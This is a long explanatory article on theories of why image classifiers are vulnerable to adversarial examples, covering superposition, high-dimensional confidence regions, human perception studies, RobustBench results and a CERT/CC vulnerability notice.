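Photographs don't form perpendicular clusters, and the formal conditions are far from practice. With 100 clusters and the amount of scatter in Li and colleagues' data, Frei and colleagues' theorem applies only when each input has more than 8 billion numbers. The experiments show similar behaviour at ordinary sizes, but most of them also use artificial data and two-layer networks.

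Another difficulty is that the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues describe where gradient flow ends up if it continues forever. The slow rates proved in 2026 suggest that real training may stop long before it gets close to that point. Li and colleagues' result is stronger here because it covers a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. In their setting, the network becomes fragile soon after it learns the task.

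The experiment with finer labels is the closest these explanations come to a test on deep networks. It changed the supposed cause, and robustness changed as predicted. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on all ten classes and still fail on nearly every image under attack. ImageNet's labels distinguish more than 100 breeds of dog, and networks trained on them are also easy to fool. If averaging explains the remaining vulnerability, the averaging must involve features finer than these classes.

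The perturbations don't match well either. On clustered data, a single perturbation made from the class averages fools the network on nearly every input. For photographs, a perturbation made from averages of the raw pixels would look like a faint, blurred picture, whereas perturbations computed for ordinary networks look like noise. Some perturbations work on many photographs at once, but they are generally much larger than those computed for a single image.

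Li and colleagues conjecture that deep networks average in more complicated ways, perhaps by combining many local, meaningful features into one fragile feature. The network would then average internal features rather than pixels, and the resulting perturbation could still look like noise. To test this, researchers would have to identify the separate features inside a trained network and check whether attacks push against many of them at once.

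## A toy network that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions: the explanation from overlapping representations

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a wheel or a floppy ear. An attacker may be able to change one feature by slightly changing many others that overlap with it.

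Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested this link to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They mainly wanted to know why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis, at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition might be the primary cause.

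### Two features in one number

Suppose a layer has to pass on two non-negative features, x1 and x2, but can output only one number, h. It can output h = x1 − x2. The next layer then estimates x1 as max(0, h) and x2 as max(0, −h). If x1 is 0.8 and x2 is 0, both estimates are correct. But if x2 increases to 0.3, h drops to 0.5, so the estimates are 0.5 and 0, and both are wrong.

This arrangement works well if the two features rarely occur together. A feature is sparse if it is zero on most inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that as two such features become sparser, ReLU readings recover almost all the variation in both. Without a nonlinear step such as ReLU, the readings lose at least half of the variation in each.

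In a layer with more dimensions, each feature has its own direction, and the layer's output h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To read feature i, the network measures how far h extends along that feature's direction w_i. If all the directions have length 1, the reading is

$$w_i\cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the correct value. The other terms are interference from other features, each weighted by its overlap w_i · w_j, which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. A layer with 500 dimensions can have only 500 perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular.

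Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks use this extra room when features are sparse. One of their networks had two dimensions for five features. When all the features were common, it stored the two most important and did not store the other three. When five equally important features each occurred in 5% of inputs, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

### How small overlaps add up

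Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. If each occurs in 1% of inputs, about four are present at a time. If their typical value is 0.5, together they add about 0.2 to the reading of the target. The network can remove most of this interference by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero.

An attacker can produce combinations of features that ordinary inputs never contain. If the attacker raises all 400 features by 0.05, each adds 0.005 to the target feature's reading, for a total of 2.0. The L2 norm of this change is √400 × 0.05 = 1. A change of the same size to the target feature alone would raise the reading by only 1.0. The network therefore responds as though the target feature were strongly present, although the attacker has not changed it.

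The linear explanation for the panda also relied on many small changes adding up. In the superposition account, the weights that make this possible result from storing many features in limited space. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network might keep these overlaps even with unlimited training data, because storing more features lowers its average error. If so, more examples alone would not solve the problem.

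The best attack on the target also changes the target itself a little. With an L2 norm of 1, it raises the reading by √(1 + 400 × 0.1²) = √5, or about 2.24. The 5 under the square root is also the number of features per dimension, by Elhage and colleagues' measure. Leaving aside the constant and the ReLU, the squared error an attacker can cause in a feature's reading should therefore grow in proportion to the number of features per dimension. Their experiments roughly matched this prediction: vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

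### Changing superposition in a toy network

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with a network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to rebuild all 100:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here x is the list of features, W holds the weights, b holds the constants and x′ is the rebuilt list. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′. The network rebuilds its input rather than classifying it, so an attack succeeds to the extent that it makes x′ less accurate.

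The direction of each stored feature has a length of about 1, so the sum of all the squared weights roughly equals the number of stored features. Dividing this sum by the network's 20 dimensions gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. Researchers can't calculate this for an image network because they don't know its features.

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing how sparse the features were. They trained 30 networks, from one in which every feature was present in every input to one in which each feature was present in only 10% of inputs. Sparser features led to more superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable to perturbations 10% as long as the average input. For attacks calculated directly from the weights, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

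Making features sparser also changes the inputs the network is tested on. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, make the networks look more robust, because an attacker has fewer active neurons to exploit. They also trained networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, which changes the network but not the sparsity of the features. These networks had fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack than normally trained networks at the same sparsity. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried something similar, but they could remove superposition completely only by training on attacks with 80% of the input's length.

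Vulnerability depended on more than the amount of superposition. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Vulnerability also dipped sharply when the features formed antipodal pairs, two features with exactly opposite directions, like x1 and x2 above. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others, but they don't explain the dip. One possible reason is that each feature in a pair overlaps with only one other. Raising one can hide the other but can't make it appear when it is absent, because ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

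In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by making networks drop non-robust features. In the same kind of toy network, he multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and treated those 70 as non-robust. At every sparsity he tried, adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70. At the two highest sparsities, ordinary training dropped none.

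This result would connect superposition to the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, but the test was easy. The permitted perturbation had a length of roughly 1, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so the network lost little by ignoring all of them.

### Looking for superposition in image networks

Researchers estimate an image network's features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the outputs of one of the image network's layers. If the layer produces 512 numbers, one of Gorton and Lewis's autoencoders expands them into 4,096, sets all but a few to zero, and approximates the original 512 from those that remain. Each of the 4,096 numbers has its own direction in the layer's space and ideally corresponds to one feature.

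Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on four versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of nonzero values allowed (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks with smaller errors. Superposition should make rebuilding harder, so they concluded that the robust networks had less of it.

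They could think of no other explanation for the smaller errors, but outputs that vary in fewer directions, for example, would also be easier to rebuild, even if their features overlapped just as much. The autoencoders are also an uncertain guide. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

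Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active, since an attack that exploits interference should activate extra ones. In ResNet18's last stage, the average was 126 for ordinary images and 351 for images attacked with projected gradient descent, but only 128 for images attacked with FGSM, the single-step attack. FGSM also fools ImageNet networks on many images, so an attack can apparently succeed without activating many extra features at that stage.

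Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found stronger evidence against a simple link. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated the number of features from how evenly the activity was spread among them. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy networks, where superposition can be measured directly from the weights, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the direct measure.

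Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced superposition in some cases and increased it in others, depending on the task and the size of the network. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. The number of effective features as much as doubled on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. This rise was smaller in narrower networks and disappeared at a quarter of the normal width.

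These results don't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network of the same design has less spare capacity than on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training might reduce superposition there. But if a network can become more robust while superposition increases, the total amount of superposition can't determine robustness. Bereska and colleagues caution that their measure depends on how the autoencoder is trained, so it is better for comparing networks than for counting features. The measure also doesn't show whether the added features overlap in ways an attacker can use.

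### Predicting the attack

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a toy classifier in which they could calculate both the best attack and the true class. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the true class is the one with the most. The network compresses this evidence into a bottleneck, a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and then computes a score for each class.

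Suppose there are four classes and two dimensions. The network can point class 1 east, class 2 north, class 3 west and class 4 south. The score for class 1 is then its own evidence minus the evidence for class 3, and classes 2 and 4 oppose each other in the same way. An attacker can change the answer from class 1 to class 2 by changing the evidence for each class by just 0.03:

| Class | Evidence | Score | Evidence after attack | Score after attack |
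|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.13 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.07 | −0.46 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the new answer is wrong. Half of the attack's effect comes from classes 3 and 4, which affect the choice between classes 1 and 2 only because they share dimensions with those two classes. If every class had its own dimension, the network would change its answer only when the class with the most evidence changed.

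In general, the perturbation that best moves the answer from class j to class k is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where W_e holds the weights leading into the bottleneck, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. To compare this formula with perturbations found by projected gradient descent, Stevinson and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

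This close match is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and projected gradient descent follows a gradient. The formula and projected gradient descent would probably agree even if none of the classes overlapped.

Changing the size of the bottleneck is a better test. When there were as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. Robust accuracy fell as they put more classes into the same number of dimensions:

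| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Having more classes can't fully explain the lower robustness, because the network was more robust with 15 classes in five dimensions (59.0%) than with 6 classes in two dimensions (31.0%).

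But overlap isn't always harmful, even in this task. Three classes in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart, so every pair overlaps by −0.5. Evidence for any class then lowers the scores of the other two equally, and the class with the most evidence always scores highest. As Gorton and Lewis suspected, the arrangement matters as well as the amount of overlap.

### Why attacks would transfer

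Superposition could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if separate networks arrange their features similarly. Rotating all the directions together leaves every overlap unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that the arrangement depends on which features often occur together, because a network benefits from keeping those features from interfering with each other.

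Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs occurred together. For each kind of data, they trained several networks from different random starting weights. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring, with neighbours tending to occur together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way and 98% transferred.

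This would fit Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial digits transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, since the same features should occur together in both halves. Changing the supposed cause produced the expected effect, but only in small networks with artificial data.

### A bottleneck in a vision transformer

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a bottleneck just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between the class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores for classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

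On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck, but 0.16 with ten dimensions, enough for each class to have its own. Without the bottleneck, increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training choices can therefore produce similar overlaps without a deliberate bottleneck.

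These correlations show that overlaps influence how an attack affects the other classes, not how easily it succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues also measured accuracy under attack with a permitted change of 2/255:

| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Giving each class its own dimension barely helped against attack. Of the images each network originally classified correctly, the network with two dimensions still got 20% right under attack, compared with 15% for the network with ten. The researchers argue from these figures that vulnerability doesn't simply come from a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened. The figures also suggest that overlap between the final class directions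 is not the main reason these networks are easy to fool. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

### The primary cause or one of several

Gorton and Lewis think superposition could explain every major fact about adversarial examples that they know of. Perturbations would look like noise because they alter many features unrelated except for their overlap. Adversarial training would lower accuracy because a network that gives up superposition can store fewer features. Networks trained on perturbed images with the wrong labels would still learn to classify ordinary images because the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features. Elhage and colleagues had listed some of these possibilities as the case for a "superposition maximalist stance", but they did not adopt it.

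Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they can't say how large a part it plays in image networks. Stevinson and colleagues make a narrower claim, that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. Their toy experiments support this for the arrangements their networks learned, though the three directions at 120 degrees show that not every arrangement is sufficient.

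Some fragile classifiers probably have no superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s has no intermediate layer in which features could overlap, yet it misclassified almost every image altered with FGSM. Superposition might still be the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks, but the linear classifier shows that small changes can add up to a wrong answer without it.

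Stevinson and colleagues also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. If superposition makes features fragile, the same pattern in a photograph could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its dimensions. Researchers could test this by finding the same feature in several image networks, measuring how much it overlaps with other features in each, and checking whether it is easier to attack where the overlap is larger.

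A more direct test would reduce superposition in an image network without changing anything else, then measure whether the network became more robust. Nobody yet knows how to do this. Widening the layers would give the features more dimensions, but Stevinson and colleagues note that larger networks seem to represent more features, so the overlap might not decrease.

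## Eighteen image classifiers compared with natural images and human vision

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues reported that the set of all images a network confidently assigns to one class extends in vastly more directions than photographs of that class do. They proposed this as the reason adversarial examples exist. Unlike superposition, this set is something researchers can measure without looking inside the network.

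### Everything a network calls a cat

For a class c, the high-confidence region is

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

where D is how many numbers make up an image, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Salvatore and colleagues call this region a perceptual manifold. For the class "cat", it contains the photographs that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, along with any other arrangement of pixels, however meaningless, that gets the same response.

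Nobody can list all these images, so the researchers sampled them. They started with pure noise, made of random numbers between 0 and 1. They computed the gradient of the log-probability of "cat", moved the image a little in the direction that raised it, and reset any number below 0 to 0 and any number above 1 to 1. They repeated this until the probability passed 90%. The procedure resembles projected gradient descent, but it starts from noise instead of a photograph and has no limit ε on the total change. They collected up to a million images per class. For a network with ordinary training, the results still look like noise to a person.

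To estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, Salvatore and colleagues used the participation ratio. It starts from the variance of the samples along a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that movements along different directions are uncorrelated. If these variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

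Suppose an image consists of three numbers. If the samples have a variance of 1 in each of the three directions, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 10²/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction.

| Network | Numbers per image | High-confidence region | Photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
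| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A different estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the standard network's region, where the estimate was still rising at a million samples.

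CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, can score how well an image fits any text. Ordinary cat photographs score about 0.3 for "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6, and gradient ascent still found images that reached it but look like noise. They also replaced the caption with a string of random letters. The region of images that CLIP matched to this string had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

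### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the region a network confidently classifies as "cat" fills so much of the space of images that every photograph of a dog is close to it. In the same way, a fly in a room can be several metres from a sheet of paper but is never far from an object that fills most of the room. Explanations based on concentration of measure attribute adversarial examples to the dimension of the inputs or the data, which training can't change, but the dimension of a network's high-confidence region does depend on training.

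They made the argument precise for an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a mean square of 1/6. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. With D = 3,072, these directions contribute 510 if d is 10, but only 2 if d is 3,060. The other part of the formula is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too short to reach the image. For radii between 6 and 30, Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d rose to its maximum.

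The formula also shows that high dimension isn't enough to bring a region close to a typical image. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but tiny radii has an average squared distance of 512, the same as a single point. The participation ratio doesn't reflect this, because it stays the same even if a region shrinks to a millionth of its size. Even the large ellipsoid is about 7 (the square root of 50) from a typical image, whereas in Shamir and colleagues' experiments, a perturbation with an average L2 norm of 0.30 was enough to fool a CIFAR-10 network. So the toy model suggests why a bigger region would be closer, but not why adversarial examples are as close as they are.

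Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that compares networks under a common set of attacks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The researchers plotted this trend but did not give a correlation coefficient. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

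The regions with fewer dimensions were also further from random noise. The squared distance that gradient ascent travelled was close to zero for the largest regions and about 600 for the smallest. Two random images are 512 apart on this scale, so gradient ascent evidently did not take the shortest route. For a few classes in the most robust networks, the samples began to look like the right animal. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, this happened for horses, dogs and deer, whose regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

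### What the starting noise contributes

The trend across 18 networks doesn't show that a large region causes vulnerability. Nearly all these networks had some form of adversarial training, which could make a network robust and shrink its regions as a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that other training methods could reduce the dimension directly, but they did not test this. If a network trained that way became robust without being trained on attacks, that would be good evidence for their explanation.

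The confidence threshold also affects the networks unequally. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about ordinary test images, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the images they get right. A threshold of 90% therefore excludes many real photographs from a robust network's region. Some of the drop in dimension could reflect this difference in confidence.

A more serious concern is that every sample starts from noise. Pure noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072, though chance variation would lower the value measured from a million samples to about 3,063. At ImageNet size, the same calculation gives about 131,000. The figures for the two standard networks match these almost exactly, which suggests that their samples are still mostly the original noise.

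The distance travelled strongly affects the ratio. If gradient ascent adds variance to the noise in just ten directions, and the added variance in all equals a tenth of the noise's total variance, the ratio drops from 3,072 to about 870. Samples that travel further therefore tend to have fewer dimensions, so the relationship between dimension and distance is partly a result of the method.

The measurement is valid, because the noisy images do belong to the region. But for a standard network, a participation ratio near 3,072 mostly means that a small change can make the network confidently classify nearly any noise image as a cat, which is very close to the fact that the dimension is supposed to explain.

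As a control for the starting point, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure from photographs of other classes instead of noise and measured the distance to the "truck" region. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise, and the order of the networks was much the same. This supports using noise to compare distances, but they did not measure the dimension again from these samples. The result with the random-letter caption also does not rule out that the ratio mostly reflects the starting noise. If it does, a meaningless caption should give the same result as a meaningful one, as it did.

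One network fits the explanation poorly. Its robust accuracy was 43.21%, but the participation ratio of its "frog" region was 3,016, barely below that of a standard network. Its lowest ratio, for dogs, was 1,397. A network can evidently become much more robust while some of its regions still extend in nearly every direction.

### A measurement that starts from photographs

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues had already measured similar regions in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), without starting from noise. (Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers.) The 2022 method relies on how flat objects intersect. In three dimensions, two lines usually miss each other, but a line and a plane usually meet, because their dimensions add up to at least three. The same rule holds in 3,072 dimensions. If a random flat slice with d dimensions reliably meets a region, the region has at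 least about 3,072 − d dimensions.

They took a training image from another class, chose a random slice through it, and searched only within that slice for an image that the network would assign to the target class with at least 50% probability. They increased the slice's number of dimensions until the search succeeded. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, so all ten regions had more than 3,000. Starting noise can't explain this result, so the high dimension seems to be real, although this method also depends partly on how large and how near the region is.

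However, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Wider networks and networks trained on more images also had higher-dimensional regions. Averaging the outputs of several networks was the only technique they tried that improved performance while lowering the regions' dimension.

They did not measure robustness to adversarial attacks, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. But Ford and colleagues found that robustness to noise and robustness to attacks often improve together. If smaller regions made networks robust, one would expect them to help with noise too. The opposite trend makes it more likely that adversarial training produces both the robustness and the smaller regions that Salvatore and colleagues observed.

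The comparison with people is also indirect, because it uses photographs to stand in for everything a person would recognise as a cat. People also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with visible noise, so the set of images they would accept is certainly larger than the set of photographs. This difference probably doesn't close the gap between 10 dimensions and 3,060.

In a broader comparison, Hoak, Li and McDaniel evaluated 144 models on 105 benchmarks, including measures of how closely the models match human behaviour and brain activity. On average, similarity to people was only weakly correlated with robustness to attacks, which gives only limited support to the idea that networks must see as people do before they can be robust.

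### Robust accuracy today

As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy that had held up on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table was 73.71%, for a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024. The 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison is for the same network with a processing step added after training. A stronger attack that approximates the gradient of that step later cut the figure to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with examples made for a related network.

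Progress has slowed. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues introduced scores 44.04% in the same table. The best network scored 65.87% by October 2020, and the best score rose by less than eight points over the next four years.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported a record of 71.0% on ImageNet, using a network with a billion weights and a training set of a billion images. The usual limit for ImageNet is 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10, so the two records aren't directly comparable.

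To find out how far scale could take adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfectly realistic synthetic images, one of them is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{M^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is a loss that combines ordinary and adversarial errors, N is the number of weights and M the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Adding weights shrinks the part with N, and adding images shrinks the part with M, but E remains however large both become. The estimate of E was 0.48, and the formula predicted a loss of 0.53 after 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times more than they spent on their best network. The predicted ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy comes from this remaining loss.

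The fitted formulas also indicated that the previous record-holding network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same amount of computation but more images. It was about one percentage point more robust.

They suspected that the ceiling was due to faulty test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had got wrong. The people classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network did, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

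The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of a different object.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid images therefore don't explain why the network does worse than people, though they can explain why nobody reaches 100% on this test. The human estimate also comes from only three raters, all from the research team.

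### Whether the same perturbations affect people

The invalid images came from attacks on a robust network. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether perturbations made for ordinary networks also affect people. Its 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

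The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps, enough for people to notice. The researchers added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blur at the edges of human vision, then designed the perturbations to fool all ten at once. As a control, they added the same perturbations to the images upside down. The upright perturbations fooled networks outside the original ten 57% to 89% of the time, but the inverted ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

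People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright version than with the inverted one, and 29 of 35 were less accurate than with unperturbed images. To test whether the perturbations merely hid the object, Elsayed and colleagues showed people an image such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog", and offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers. People chose the targeted class more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than hide the object. Given unlimited time, however, people generally classified the perturbed images correctly.

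*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, with 389 people, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some groups of questions, participants chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the version that looked more like a truck.

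Even with a change of two brightness steps, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. The human effect is tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. People gave different answers to different questions about the same pair of images, so they can't simply have been choosing the more distorted one. They still saw an omelette, and in a separate test they made few errors when naming single images perturbed by up to 16 steps.

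Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained far larger effects by using adversarially trained networks to make the perturbations. They recruited 119 people online, showed each image for 200 milliseconds and offered nine answers, such as "dog", "fish" and "insect". The perturbations had an L2 norm of up to 30. Each image consists of 150,528 numbers, so a norm of 30 means a typical change of about 20 brightness steps per number. The L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130.

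At this limit, perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from a robust network, people failed to choose the original class about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target class, with the same limit, did not work. People abandoned the original class about as often at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on very brief viewing.

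When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise, people chose the target class 70% of the time, though for some classes the images were often unconvincing. People can therefore assign a class to images far from any photograph. They can also assign a class to images much closer to a photograph of another class than two photographs usually are to each other. But the changes were large by the standards of this field. The panda perturbation had an L2 norm of about 2.7, less than a tenth of the limit here. It also took about twice as large a change to disrupt people as often as a robust network.

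It isn't always clear that people in such experiments are making a mistake. If a perturbation adds a visible dog's face to a photograph of a fish, "dog" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues could count their participants' answers as errors because people with more time gave the original label. Gaziv and colleagues had no comparable standard, so their results show how easily an image's apparent class can change, but don't quite show that people are easy to fool.

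Other work on whether people and networks respond alike conflicts. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate the labels networks gave to images such as television static and collages of features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues. In its own experiments, agreement fell to near chance after the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers.

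The small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured is harder to explain as guessing. They attribute it to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. This fits the explanation based on non-robust features better than the view that perturbations exploit only quirks of individual networks. It also means people may be able to perceive some of these features slightly, though they seem to give them very little weight. An explanation that relies on something only artificial networks have, such as ReLU neurons, would also need to account for why people share the bias.

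Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference between 52% and 85.3%, including people's richer visual experience, their use of vision for more than naming objects, and the feedback connections in the brain. Elsayed and colleagues also considered feedback, but pointed out that people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable to perturbations that these networks can't generate. Every perturbation in these experiments was made for a network and then tested on people, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's. Nobody therefore knows how accurate people would be under an attack designed for their own visual system.

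## A vulnerability notice for neural networks as a class

On 19 March 2020, while researchers were still debating the cause of adversarial examples, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University issued notice VU#425163. CERT/CC publishes notices about security flaws in software, and this one was about a flaw in neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent in general.

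### A notice with no product, version or patch

Security notices are normally about a specific product or version. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Apache, a program that runs websites. If a scanning tool finds version 2.2.31 on a machine, it can look up that version, find a known vulnerability and advise the administrator to install a newer one. VU#425163 covers neural networks as a class, so it gives a scanning tool no product or version to look up.

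CERT/CC named no product and contacted no vendor, because the notice is about a method rather than one company's use of it. CERT/CC would have struggled to list the affected products anyway, since companies seldom disclose which learning algorithms their products use. The notice lists no version numbers either. CERT/CC located the vulnerability "in the algorithm", so a new version of a classifier will also have it if the developers train it the same way.

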